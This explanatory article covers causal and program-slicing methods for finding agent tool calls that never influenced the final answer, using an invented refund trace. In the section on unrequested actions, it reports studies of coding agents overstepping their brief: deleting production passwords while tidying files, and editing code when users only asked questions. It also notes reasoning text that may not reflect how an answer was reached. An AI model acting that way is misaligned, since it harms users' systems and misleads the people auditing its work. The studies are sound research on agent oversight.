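# Detecting Agent Actions Whose Outputs Never Influence the Final Answer

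## What is an inert action in an agent's trace?

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly calls tools, such as a database, a search engine or a calculator, and reads their results until it gives an answer. A trace is the ordered record of one run, including the reasoning text, tool calls, tool results and final answer. A step in a trace is either a tool call with its result or a unit of reasoning text. An inert action is a step whose output had no influence on the final answer, under a stated test of influence. The test must be stated because the same step can be inert under one reasonable test and influential under another.

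### The loop, the context and the trace

A language model cannot run anything by itself. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model writes a structured request naming a tool and its arguments, and the application around the model runs the operation. The application, which engineers call a harness, then calls the model again with the original messages, the model's earlier response and the new result, and repeats this for as long as the model keeps requesting tools. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the same process in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

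A model's context is the text it receives on a given call. The model keeps nothing between calls, so the context has to include the question, the instructions and every earlier request and result. For example, a price that a database returned at the start of the run is still in the context when the model writes its answer. A tool call influences later output mainly through the result it leaves in the context, though it can also do so through the outside world, as when it edits a file that a later call reads. But a result can be in the context without affecting what the model writes, and the trace doesn't show which results had an effect.

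The trace can also differ from the model's context. When a conversation nears the model's length limit, the harness may replace it with a summary. The model then works from the summary, while the trace still holds the original. In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) found at least one such replacement in 9.7% of the 4,265 coding sessions they collected from 43 developers. Their logs came from two coding agents, Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. Both store tool calls and results as plain text but encrypt the model's reasoning, so someone reading the log can often see the actions but not the stated reasons for them.

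A user's request in that collection led to 10.8 tool calls on average, but the median was two, and one request in a hundred led to 113 or more.

### A refund in eight calls

In the following invented trace, a shop's support agent is asked how many euros the shop owes for returned order 4471. It makes eight calls, one at a time.

| Call | Tool | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | get_order | $120, customer C-17 |
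| 2 | get_customer | a loyalty tier |
| 3 | search_policy | "full refund within 30 days, half after" |
| 4 | get_delivery_date | 12 days ago |
| 5 | exchange rate, first source | 0.90 |
| 6 | exchange rate, second source | 0.90 |
| 7 | calculator | 108 |
| 8 | send_confirmation, to C-17 | "ok" |

The agent answers: 108 euros.

Call 1 clearly influenced the answer, since it supplied the $120. Call 2 was clearly inert, because no later step mentions the loyalty tier, the policy makes no exception for loyal customers, and the answer would be 108 whatever the tier was. The later calls are harder to classify.

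Call 4, the delivery date, determined which calculation the agent requested, although the number 12 appears nowhere in that calculation (120 × 0.90) or later in the trace. If the parcel had arrived 40 days ago, the agent should have halved the refund and answered 54 euros. A reader who looked only for reused values would wrongly judge the call inert. This is a control dependence, in which a step's result decides which later step the agent takes without its value being copied into that step. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) makes the general point that a step can have almost no direct effect on the outcome but a large total effect, because it changed what a later step did. Call 3, the policy, is much the same. Its words "full refund" don't show up in the arithmetic because a full refund means multiplying by one.

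Calls 5 and 6 fetched the same exchange rate. Deleting either one doesn't change the agent's answer of 108, because the other still supplies 0.90, but the agent has no rate if both are deleted. This is overdetermination, where two or more steps each suffice for the answer, so removing any one alone changes nothing. It would be odd to conclude that the exchange rate had no influence, and nearly as odd to pick one call as the real source, because the calculator's input was 0.90 and the trace does not show which call the model took it from. The second lookup may also have served as a check. If it had returned 0.80, the agent might have looked for a third source.

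The calculator in call 7 returned 108, the number in the answer. But most language models can multiply 120 by 0.90 unaided, so the answer would probably have been the same without the call. Call 7 counts as influential if the test is whether the number came from the calculator, but probably not if the test is whether the agent needed the call.

Call 8, which sent the email, is inert under the definition above because its output, "ok", contributed nothing to the figure of 108. The call still put a message in a customer's inbox. Calling a step "inert" means only that its output didn't influence the answer, so the step may still have been harmful or useful.

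Detector builders have not always distinguished these cases. *ET-Agent* (2026) instructs a judge model to label a tool call redundant if its result repeats earlier content, goes unused in later reasoning, or does not contribute to the final answer. In the refund trace, call 6 repeats an earlier result but may have served as a check. A judge might consider call 4 unused because no later step contains its value, although the call contributed a great deal. An engineer cannot use a single yes-or-no label for all these cases to determine which calls are safe to drop.

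### Why anyone looks for inert actions

The most obvious reason is money. Providers charge by the token, which is a word or a piece of one, and the harness sends the whole context each time it runs the model. In the refund trace, the model runs nine times, once for each of the eight tool calls and once for the answer. The loyalty tier from call 2 is part of the input on seven of those runs. If all eight results were the same length, the model would process the equivalent of 36 results in total. For $n$ calls, the total is $n(n+1)/2$, which grows roughly with the square of the number of calls.

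Providers reduce this cost by caching, which means charging much less for text they have already processed. Re-reading still makes up most of the bill, at 59.5% of total cost according to Zhu and colleagues. Park, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses*, found that its share rose with the length of the run, up to 73%. They also note that a trivial file search, made when the context already holds 100,000 tokens, can cost as much as 10,000 tokens of new input, however short its result. An inert call therefore adds the cost of the extra model run that requests it and a further cost each time the model re-reads the result.

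How much of this spending is waste depends on the measure. Park and colleagues found that agents never used 36% of tool outputs, while *CARE-PO* (2026) marked 61.0% of one model's calls as removable. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides indirect evidence from running eight models four times each on 500 software bugs. The most expensive of the four runs cost about twice as much as the cheapest. Accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the next and then levelled off, while repeated viewing and editing of the same file increased sharply in the expensive runs. Repetition only suggests inertness, because an agent may have good reason to reopen a file it has just edited.

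A log full of tool calls can also mislead people about how the agent reached its answer. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (Guo, Yu et al., 2026) opens with an agent that had to name the material of a glove in a street-food photograph. The agent wrote and ran code, then answered. The code only reloaded and displayed the original picture, without cropping or zooming, but it looks like image analysis to a reader of the trace. A model without tools got the answer right on the first attempt.

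The same team then measured how common this was in two open-source agents for questions about images, DeepEyesV2 and Thyme. They compared each agent with two alternatives, the same agent told not to write code and a separately trained model that had never seen a tool call. For 93.2% of the problems that DeepEyesV2 solved with tools, at least one alternative also solved the problem. For Thyme, the figure was 96.0%. This is good evidence that the agents seldom needed their tools. It is weaker evidence about influence within a particular run, because an agent may still have relied on a result it could have done without, as with the calculator in call 7. The percentages also don't carry over to an agent that queries private records, because no model can work out the price of order 4471 from general knowledge.

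Reasoning text raises the same worry. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, tracked the probability that reasoning models gave to their final answer after each step of reasoning. The probability typically jumped to a high level well before the reasoning ended and then stayed there. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, saw this mostly on easy recall questions, and found that reasoning on harder questions did track the model's uncertainty. So a long and careful-looking derivation may have led the model to its answer, or the model may have written much of it after settling on the answer.

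This matters most to people who have to rely on the log afterwards. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks developers to build logs from which authorised parties can reconstruct an agent's decisions, including how retrieved information influenced them. A harness can record that a call happened and what it returned, but influence is harder to log. *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), stresses that influence is an inference about what would have happened otherwise, and that the order of events in a log does not establish it. The agent's own account does not establish it either, since a model may cite a passage it did not use or act on a stored note it never mentions.

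An action like call 8 needs another explanation if the answer did not need the email. The shop's instructions may require a confirmation for every refund query, or the agent may have gone beyond its brief, since the question was only how much the shop owed. The trace may not show which explanation is right. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) observes that a tool history can show that a message was sent without showing which request authorised its recipient.

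Agents sometimes do more than they were asked to. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents harmless requests, such as tidying a folder, in settings that offered chances to overstep. In one scenario, several agents deleted the only copy of a set of production passwords along with the unneeded files. Out-of-scope actions occurred in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs for three products that act without asking, and in 0.2% to 4.5% for a fourth, OpenHands, which stops to ask the user. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) tested a situation closer to the refund case, with simulated users who only asked questions and never requested a change. By a judge model's count, the three tested models still changed files in 6, 15 and 31 of 100 sessions. A human checker agreed with the judge on only 7 of 10 sampled cases.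 The disagreements were all about edits to comments or documents that didn't change the program's behaviour, so the rates for consequential edits are probably lower.

A search for inert actions would catch some unrequested actions and miss others. When asked how feasible a change was, one of Lim and Neo's models made the change and replied that it was feasible because it had already done it. Nobody had requested the edit, but it was not inert because it shaped the answer. If an action with outside effects is flagged as inert, that is a reason to ask why the agent took it, but the same question may be needed for actions that aren't flagged.

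### Slicing and ablation

One way to find inert actions is to trace which outputs later steps used. The analyst draws a dependency graph, with steps as nodes and an edge wherever a later step used an earlier one's output, and follows the edges backwards from the final answer. The steps reached this way form the backward slice, and any step outside it may be inert. Park and colleagues built such a graph by having a language model label each turn of a run with the earlier turns it depended on. Slicing uses the finished trace, so the agent doesn't have to be run again. The results depend on which edges the analyst draws. If edges are drawn only for copied values, the slice of the refund trace contains call 1, the exchange-rate calls and the calculator. It correctly leaves out the loyalty tier and the email, but it also leaves out the policy and the delivery date. Those last two are false positives,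 meaning steps flagged as inert that did influence the answer.

The other way is ablation, which means deleting or altering a step and measuring the change in the answer. Guo and colleagues did this by replacing a tool's result with an empty placeholder and letting the model write its final answer from what remained. In the refund trace, an analyst could change the delivery date from 12 days ago to 40 and rerun the agent from that point. This is called replay, and it lets the agent request a different calculation. An answer of 54 euros would show that the date influenced the answer, which a search for copied values had missed. But ablation can miss influence too. An analyst who deletes one call at a time will find that the answer stays the same without call 5 and also without call 6, and will flag both exchange-rate lookups as inert.

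## When does an action count as having influenced the answer?

Slicing and ablation give different results for parts of the refund trace because they use different ideas of influence. *Two Concepts of Causation*, by the philosopher Ned Hall, distinguishes "dependence", where one event would not have happened without another, from "production", where one event helped to bring another about. The two usually occur together, but not in calls 5 and 6, which looked up the same exchange rate. Each call gave the model the figure 0.90, but the answer did not depend on either one alone.

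### Four tests

Four tests make these ideas concrete enough to apply to a trace. A step influenced the answer

- by reference, if later steps reused part of its output and a chain of such reuse leads to the answer;
- by removal, if the answer changes when the analyst deletes the step and reruns the agent from that point, without letting it repeat the deleted call;
- by substitution, if the answer changes when the analyst keeps the call but replaces its result with one chosen alternative;
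- by range, if at least one result that the tool could plausibly have returned would have changed the answer.

The table applies all four to the refund trace. "Yes" means the step counts as influential, and brackets show the alternative result. Some entries are guesses because they depend on how a particular model would react.

| Call | Reference | Removal | Substitution | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
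| 1, order | yes | yes | yes ($150) | yes |
| 2, customer | no | no | no (a higher tier) | no |
| 3, policy | no | unclear | yes ("half refund within 30 days") | yes |
| 4, delivery date | no | unclear | no (20 days ago) | yes (45 days ago) |
| 5, first rate | yes | no | unclear (0.80) | probably (0.92, marked as newer) |
| 6, second rate | yes | no | unclear (0.80) | probably (0.92, marked as newer) |
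| 7, calculator | yes | probably not | probably (118) | no |
| 8, confirmation | no | no | no ("failed") | no |

Call 4 shows why substitution and range need separate columns. Changing the delivery date from 12 days ago to 20 doesn't change the answer, because both fall within the 30-day limit, but a date 45 days back would make the answer 54. So a substitution that leaves the answer unchanged shows only that this one alternative had no effect. The range test avoids this problem, but the analyst has to judge which results are plausible. The table is based on the assumption that call 2 can return only a loyalty tier. If customer records sometimes carried a note such as "already refunded", call 2 would count as influential by range.

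The removal entries for calls 3 and 4 are unclear because a model without the policy or the date might decline to give a figure, or might assume a full refund and still answer 108. In the second case, the answer would not change, which would hide the influence of the missing information.

The tests give a different mix of results for call 7. The answer quotes the call's result, but the model could calculate 120 × 0.90 itself, so deleting the call would probably change nothing. If the analyst made the calculator return 118, the model might well copy the wrong figure. But a working calculator can only return 108, so no plausible result would have changed the answer.

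Call 8, the email, has no influence under any of the four tests, but only because they all measure influence on the answer. If the outcome were the customer's inbox, the removal test would count the email as influential. An analyst has to specify both the outcome and the test.

A search that finds nothing is similar to call 4. Suppose the agent had also searched for exceptions to the refund policy and found none. The empty result contains nothing to quote, and the answer would still be 108 without the search. But the search was influential by range, because finding an exception for sale items could have changed the refund.

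### Interventions on a trace

Removal, substitution and range all concern what would have happened otherwise. A structural causal model gives that question a definite answer. Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, describe such a model as a set of variables with an equation for each one that the model is meant to explain. Factors outside the model fix the remaining variables. For the refund, let $P$ be the price in dollars, $D$ the days since delivery, $R$ the exchange rate and $A$ the answer:

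$$A = P \times m(D) \times R, \qquad m(D) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } D \le 30 \\ \tfrac{1}{2} & \text{if } D > 30 \end{cases}$$

An intervention, written with the do-operator as $do(D = 45)$, replaces whatever normally determines $D$ with the constant 45 and leaves every other equation unchanged. Solving again gives $120 \times \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.90 = 54$. An intervention affects only downstream variables, so forcing the calculator to return 54 would not change the delivery date. Intervening also differs from looking up old traces in which the parcel arrived 45 days ago, since those orders may differ in price or in other ways.

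*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) models an agent's run as a series of steps. At each step, the language model draws an action from a probability distribution that depends on its context, and the environment returns a result. Because the model's choices are partly random, the analyst reruns the agent several times after an intervention and compares the distributions of outcomes. Shah defines one operation that forces the action and another that replaces the result, so the analyst can separate the effect of making a call from the effect of what it returned.

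Separating a call from its result matters when the call influences the model regardless of what it returns. For example, an agent might state a claim more firmly after any web search, even one with irrelevant results. Removal would detect this effect because it deletes both the request and the result, but substitution and range would miss it because they leave the request in place.

Interventions also expose a weakness in the reference test. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, points out that dependence is not always transitive. In an example he takes from Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depended on the boulder, and the survival depended on the ducking, but the hiker would also have survived if the boulder had never moved.

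Something similar happens when an exchange-rate service times out and the agent turns to another one. The timeout led to the second lookup, which supplied the rate, but the answer would have been 108 even without the timeout. Mueller, writing about components inside neural networks, advises reading each edge of a causal graph as a claim about only the two nodes it connects. Similarly, a path from a step to the answer in a trace's dependency graph shows only that the step could have influenced the answer.

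### Two lookups of one exchange rate

Calls 5 and 6 overdetermine the answer, and Mueller argues that anyone who ablates one component at a time will systematically miss such causes.

The arithmetic is short. Let $v(S)$ be 1 if the agent answers 108 when it has only the lookups in the set $S$, and 0 otherwise, with the rest of the trace available throughout. Then $v(\emptyset) = 0$, and $v(\{5\}) = v(\{6\}) = v(\{5,6\}) = 1$. The effect of removing call 5 alone is

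$$v(\{5,6\}) - v(\{6\}) = 1 - 1 = 0,$$

and the same holds for call 6. Removing both has an effect of $v(\{5,6\}) - v(\emptyset) = 1$. The separate effects add up to 0, although the joint effect is 1.

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing credit, closes this gap. The analyst adds the steps one at a time in every possible order and averages what each step contributes on arrival. If call 5 comes first, it raises $v$ from 0 to 1. If it comes after call 6, it adds nothing. Its Shapley value is therefore

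$$\phi_5 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\{5\}) - v(\emptyset)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\{5,6\}) - v(\{6\})\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}(1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

By symmetry $\phi_6$ is also one half, and the two values add up to the joint effect.

Two steps can also get equal shares of one half when neither is redundant. Shah gives the opposite example, a failure that occurs only if two steps both go wrong. Correcting either step prevents the failure, so each has a removal effect of 1 and the effects add up to 2, but the Shapley values are again one half each. An analyst needs both the removal effects and the Shapley values to tell two interchangeable steps from two indispensable ones.

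The shares also depend on which steps the analyst includes. If the analyst adds call 1, which supplied the price, the agent needs call 1 and at least one of the two rate lookups. Call 1 completes this set in four of the six possible orders, and each lookup completes it in one. Call 1 therefore has a Shapley value of 2/3, and each lookup's share falls from 1/2 to 1/6 even though nothing about the lookups has changed.

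The computation needed for exact Shapley values grows quickly with the number of players. *AgentSHAP* (2025), which uses these values to score an agent's tools, reports that $n$ tools require evaluating on the order of $2^n$ combinations. If each call is a separate player, the refund trace has 256 combinations and a trace of 30 calls has more than a billion. Shah therefore estimates the values by sampling orders at random. In an artificial test where two of three steps jointly caused a failure, the estimates were 0.44, 0.45 and about 0, and their sum of 0.909 was close to the true total of 0.91.

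### Actual causation

Redundancy can also be asymmetric, as in preemption. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, uses a standard example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Her throw caused the bottle to break, even though Billy's rock would have broken it if she hadn't thrown.

Suppose an agent queries a backup exchange-rate service only if the first one fails. The first returns 0.90, so the agent never contacts the backup. If the analyst deletes the first lookup and reruns the agent, it queries the backup and again answers 108. The first lookup would count as inert under the removal test, although no other step in the original trace supplied the rate.

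Preemption has also troubled philosophers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, David Lewis published the best-known counterfactual theory in 1973 and later revised it because of doubts about its treatment of preemption.

Halpern and Pearl's answer is a definition of actual causation, meaning what caused one particular event in one particular situation. It has three conditions:

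- AC1: the candidate cause and the outcome both occurred.
- AC2: changing the candidate would have changed the outcome, if the analyst may also set some other variables to chosen values.
- AC3: the candidate contains nothing superfluous, so no smaller part of it meets AC1 and AC2.

AC2 also requires the outcome to return when the analyst restores the candidate cause to its original value, even if the other variables keep their new values. This prevents a candidate from counting as a cause only because the analyst changed the other variables.

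Under this definition, calls 5 and 6 are each a cause of the answer. If call 6 had failed, the answer of 108 would have depended on call 5, and vice versa. Halpern and Pearl reach the same conclusion about two arsonists who each drop a match, when either match by itself would have burned down the forest.

Halpern's 2015 version is stricter. The analyst may freeze other variables at the values they actually had, but may not give them new ones. In symbols, AC2 requires a set of variables $W$ with actual values $w$, and an alternative value $x'$ for the candidate $X$, such that

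$$[X \leftarrow x',\; W \leftarrow w]\ \neg\varphi,$$

where $\neg\varphi$ means that the outcome does not occur. Call 6 did return a rate, so the analyst can no longer suppose that it failed. Neither lookup is now a cause by itself. The pair is the cause, and each lookup is part of it.

The stricter version also handles the agent with a backup source. The agent never contacted the backup, so the analyst may hold that fact fixed when deleting the first lookup. Without the backup, the agent then has no rate, so the first lookup counts as a cause.

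*CausalFlow* (2026) is inspired by Halpern and Pearl but uses a simpler test on failed traces. It counts a step as responsible if replacing it and rerunning the later steps changes the outcome. Because the test doesn't freeze or change anything else, it can miss redundant lookups. It can also miss a lookup that supplied the rate if a backup would have supplied the same rate.

The two definitions give different results for a check that only confirms what the agent already had. In Halpern's example, a bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee, but the assassin has decided not to poison it. The antidote is a cause of survival under the earlier definition, because it would have mattered if there had been poison. Under the 2015 definition, it is not a cause by itself, but it forms one together with the assassin's restraint.

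Suppose the refund agent had sent its figure of 108 to a validation tool, which returned "valid". The arithmetic was right, so the check changed nothing in this run, but it would have mattered if the arithmetic had been wrong. Whether the check counts as inert depends on whether the analyst may consider an error that didn't happen.

Whether an action counts as a cause also depends on which variables the model includes. Halpern describes an engineer who switches a train from the left track to the right, when both lead to the same station. If the model records only which track the train took, the switch did not cause the arrival. If it has separate variables for "went left" and "went right", the analyst can hold "went left" at false, undo the switch and leave the train with no route. The switch then counts as a cause, although Halpern notes that one can exclude this scenario as abnormal. An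 agent's choice between two services with the same exchange rate raises the same difficulty. Halpern and Pearl accept that causal claims are relative to a model and see this as a strength, because people can then argue openly about which model is better.

Causes can also differ in degree. Chockler and Halpern (2018), in *Responsibility and Blame*, observe that each voter is less responsible for an 11–0 victory than for a 6–5 one. They measure responsibility as essentially one divided by the smallest number of changes, including the voter's own, that would reverse the result. A voter in the 11–0 election scores 1/6, and a winning voter in the 6–5 election scores 1. In the refund trace, call 1 scores 1 and each rate lookup scores 1/2.

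Unlike a Shapley value, this score doesn't depend on how many other steps the analyst includes, as long as the smallest set of changes stays the same. However, it doesn't account for how many such sets a step belongs to, a drawback that *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) explains.

### Necessary and sufficient steps

Agents behave differently from run to run, so some researchers replace yes-or-no verdicts with probabilities. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define three. Let $x$ mean that a step is present and $y$ that the agent answers 108, with $x'$ and $y'$ as their opposites. The notation $y_x$ means that the answer would be 108 if the step were present, and $y'_{x'}$ that it would not be 108 if the step were absent. Then

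$$PN = P(y'_{x'} \mid x, y), \qquad PS = P(y_x \mid x', y'), \qquad PNS = P(y_x,\, y'_{x'}).$$

The probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that a run that included the step and gave the answer would have given a different answer without the step. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that a run with neither the step nor the answer would have given the answer if the step had been added. The probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) is the chance that a run would give the answer with the step and a different answer without it.

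Call 5 has a probability of necessity (PN) near zero as long as call 6 is in the run. Its probability of sufficiency (PS) is high, because adding call 5 to a run with no exchange rate would supply one. A low PN with a high PS distinguishes a redundant lookup like call 5 from a useless one like call 2, for which both values are low.

In general, none of the three can be calculated from frequencies alone. Suppose an agent answers correctly in 90% of runs with a calculator and 60% without one. Tian and Pearl's bounds put PNS between 0.3 and 0.4. The exact value is unknown because the calculator might correct the answer in some runs and introduce an error in others, and the averages show only the net gain. If it never introduces an error, PNS is exactly 0.3.

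In *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) apply PNS to written reasoning. They start from a chain of steps that leads to the correct answer. If the intact chain always leads to that answer, a step's PNS is one minus the probability of still reaching it after the step is changed. To estimate a step's PNS, they replace the step, have a model write the rest of the reasoning several times, and score the new chains with a validation model. They drop steps whose estimated PNS falls below a threshold, and repeat until every remaining step meets it.

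The new steps must differ in meaning from the ones they replace. Otherwise the model could restate the deleted step in other words, which would make the original look unnecessary. The repeated pruning also helps with duplicate lookups. Once it removes call 5, call 6 becomes necessary and should remain, although which lookup remains depends on the order of testing.

In one setup with Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct, pruning cut the average length of reasoning on grade-school maths problems from 113.8 tokens to 26.6. On harder competition problems, the length barely fell, from 531.3 to 522.7. The method covers only chains that reach the right answer, whereas someone investigating an agent's mistake needs to know which steps influenced a wrong answer.

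Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) credit sufficiency separately from necessity in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*. They test a reasoning step once with the earlier reasoning intact and once with the numbers in that reasoning altered, so a step can count as influential even when the rest of the reasoning makes it unnecessary.

### When the measured effect misleads

Even after choosing a definition, an analyst has to account for randomness. If the analyst changes an irrelevant early step and reruns the agent, the model makes all its later choices again and may give a different answer by chance. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* demonstrates this with an artificial chain of four steps. One step retrieves a value of 0 or 1, and a later step copies that value correctly 90% of the time and reverses it otherwise. The outcome is the average of the retrieved value and the copy, so the other two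 steps, including the first, are unrelated to it. Yet redrawing the first step and everything after it had exactly the same average effect as redrawing the retrieval.

Reusing the original random draws for the later steps removes this illusion, and both irrelevant steps then show an effect of exactly zero. But a zero effect does not prove that a step had no influence. In about one run in ten, the copying step reverses the value. In those runs, changing the retrieved value raises one half of the average and lowers the other by the same amount, so the outcome does not change. If the analyst holds the copy fixed instead, the retrieval shows an effect of magnitude 0.25.

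A zero can also come from a test that changed nothing. When the copying step is perfectly reliable, resampling it always gives the same value, so the test cannot reveal the step's influence. Likewise, rerunning the calculator in call 7 would only return 108.

Shah handles randomness differently, by selecting the latest step at which a fresh choice still makes a detectable difference. In 60 runs of the artificial chain, Shah's rule selected the copying step every time, while the method that reuses random draws selected the retrieval in 52. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* treats both results as defensible. Shah's rule finds the point at which the outcome became settled, while the other method finds the step whose own choice made the difference.

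Calling an action "inert" therefore means nothing unless the analyst names the test, and the right test depends on the purpose. Halpern and Pearl distinguish whether something could change an outcome (a prospective question) from whether it actually caused one (a retrospective question). An engineer who wants to drop the delivery lookup from all future refunds is asking a prospective question, so the range test fits, and under that test the lookup has to stay. An auditor who wants to know where this run got its exchange rate is asking a retrospective question, and should expect the answer to include both call 5 and call 6.

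## How does program slicing find what a result depends on?

Program slicing finds the lines of a program that can affect a chosen value, called a slice. It began as an aid to debugging. A programmer who sees a wrong number can search only the slice for the mistake. Mark Weiser, who introduced the method, had found in an earlier study that experienced programmers already did this in their heads. Researchers who slice agent traces have adopted its main ideas, but slicing code relies on an assumption that fails for language models.

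### Static slicing

Suppose the shop calculated its refunds with ordinary code. The comments show the values for order 4471, and the four lookups change nothing outside the program.

```
1  price = get_price(4471)             # 120
2  tier  = get_tier("C-17")            # a loyalty tier
3  days  = days_since_delivery(4471)   # 12
4  rate  = get_rate()                  # 0.90
5  share = 1.0
6  if days > 30:
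7      share = 0.5
8  print(price * share * rate)         # 108
```

*Program Slicing* (Weiser, 1984) starts from a slicing criterion, which is a statement and the variables of interest there. Here the criterion is line 8 with `price`, `share` and `rate`. A slice is any program that can be made by deleting statements from the original and that gives those variables the same values at that point, for every input on which the original halts. The whole program is a slice of itself, so the aim is to find a small one.

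To do that, an analyst needs to know which statements depend on which. Ferrante, Ottenstein and Warren, in *The Program Dependence Graph and Its Use in Optimization*, distinguish two kinds of dependence. A statement has a data dependence on an earlier one if it uses a value that the earlier one set, as line 6 uses `days` from line 3. It has a control dependence on a branch if one way out of the branch always leads to the statement and the other may bypass it. Line 7 is control dependent on line 6, but line 8 is not, because the program reaches it whichever way the test turns out. In a program dependence graph, the nodes are statements and branch conditions, and the edges are both kinds of dependence.

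| Line | Sets | Reads | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | price | – | – |
| 2 | tier | – | – |
| 3 | days | – | – |
| 4 | rate | – | – |
| 5 | share | – | – |
| 6 | – | days | 3 (data) |
| 7 | share | – | 6 (control) |
| 8 | – | price, share, rate | 1, 4, 5, 7 (data) |

The slice is everything that a backward search can reach from the criterion:

```
slice    = {criterion}
to_check = {criterion}
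while to_check is not empty:
    take a statement s out of to_check
    for each statement p that s depends on:
        if p is not in slice:
            add p to slice and to to_check
```

Starting from line 8, the search first adds lines 1, 4, 5 and 7. Line 7 leads to the test on line 6, which leads to line 3. Nothing leads to line 2, so the slice leaves out the loyalty tier and keeps the other seven lines. The search follows each edge at most once, so Ottenstein and Ottenstein (1984), in *The Program Dependence Graph in a Software Development Environment*, could slice programs in linear time.

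Weiser tried slicing on 19 compilers that students had written, each with 500 to 900 executable statements. He took a slice for every output statement. On average, about nine statements per program belonged to no slice. Most were subroutines that returned immediately or loops that computed statistics the program never wrote out. An agent does something similar when it looks up a loyalty tier and never uses it.

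A slice can still contain more than it needs. Weiser proved that no algorithm can always find the smallest slice, because it would have to solve the halting problem, deciding whether an arbitrary program ever finishes. For example, suppose a line sets `x` to 1 after a block of arbitrary code. That line can affect the final value of `x` only if the block finishes. Slicers therefore include any statement they cannot rule out. The resulting slice, called safe or conservative, may contain unnecessary statements but never omits one that could affect the criterion.

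### Slicing a single run

A static slice has to allow for every input, but someone investigating a wrong result usually has one particular run in mind. In *Dynamic Program Slicing*, Korel and Laski (1988) slice the record of that run by linking each use of a variable to the statement that last set it. For order 4471, line 7 never ran, so `share` got its value from line 5. The dynamic slice is lines 1, 4, 5 and 8.

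Agrawal and Horgan's *Dynamic Program Slicing* (1990) describes a program that applies one of three formulas, depending on whether its input is negative, zero or positive. The static slice has six statements because any of the formulas might run. For an input of −1, the dynamic slice has three statements.

A statement inside a loop may get its inputs from different places each time it runs. A graph with one node per statement would mix these up, so Agrawal and Horgan give each execution its own node. An agent's trace already has this form, since two searches with the same tool are two separate steps.

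The delivery date is missing from the dynamic slice of the refund program, although the program tested it, partly because of how the programmer wrote the branch. Suppose lines 5 to 7 had instead said "if `days` is at most 30, set `share` to 1.0, otherwise set it to 0.5". The program would still print the same refund for every input, but the line that sets 1.0 would be control dependent on the test, so the dynamic slice would include both the test and the delivery date.

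### Branches that went the other way

The omission could matter in debugging. Suppose the parcel had really arrived 45 days ago and the lookup on line 3 wrongly returned 12. The program would print 108 instead of 54, and a programmer who searched only the dynamic slice would never look at line 3.

Relevant slicing fixes this by adding statements that did not affect the value but could have if they had evaluated differently, as Gyimóthy, Beszédes and Forgács explain in *An Efficient Relevant Slicing Method for Debugging*. The method checks each branch that ran between the last statement to set a variable and the statement that used it. If the other outcome could have given the variable a new value, the method adds the branch to the slice, along with whatever its condition depends on. The test on line 6 ran between lines 5 and 8, and the other outcome would have changed `share`. The relevant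 slice is therefore lines 1, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 8.

In *Experimental Evaluation of Using Dynamic Slices for Fault Location*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2005) measured how much these choices matter. They ran versions of eight programs, each version with one faulty statement, and took slices from the first wrong output. The faulty statement had influenced that output, so a slice without it had missed a real dependence.

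Slices built from data dependences alone did poorly on the smaller programs. When the fault was in an assignment, these slices left it out in every failing run of three programs, though they always included it in two larger ones. Slices that also followed control dependences included most of these faults. These fuller slices were less reliable when the fault was in a branch condition, including it in every failing run of some programs but in only 18% of the failing runs of one compression utility.

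Relevant slices always contained the fault, partly because the team excluded faults that consisted of missing code, and the method is certain to catch a single fault of the remaining kinds. But relevant slices were also larger than the other kinds of slice. In `flex`, the largest program, a failing run executed about 1,500 distinct statements. The data slice contained about 8 of them, the slice with control dependences 65, and the relevant slice 180.

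When there are several faults, even a relevant slice can miss one, because it considers only branches that the run reached. Suppose the shop gave loyal customers a full refund even after 30 days, and the program checked the loyalty tier only for late returns. A run with a 12-day-old parcel would never reach that check, so the relevant slice would leave out the tier. Yet a wrong date and a wrong tier could together produce a wrong refund.

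### Deleting lines and running the program again

A slicer that analyses dependences needs rules for every programming language it handles, and many systems combine several languages. In *ORBS*, Binkley, Gold and colleagues avoid this problem with observation-based slicing. The slicer deletes a line or a few adjacent lines, compiles and runs the program, and compares the value of interest with the original. If the value is the same, the slicer keeps the deletion. It repeats its passes through the code until a pass removes nothing.

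The method works from the last line to the first, since programs usually set a variable before they use it. In the refund program, line 8 has to stay because it prints the result. Deleting line 7 alone would leave an `if` with nothing under it, which Python rejects, so the slicer deletes lines 6 and 7 together, and the program still prints 108. Nothing now uses `days`, so lines 3 and 2 can go too. Lines 1, 4, 5 and 8 remain, the same as in the dynamic slice.

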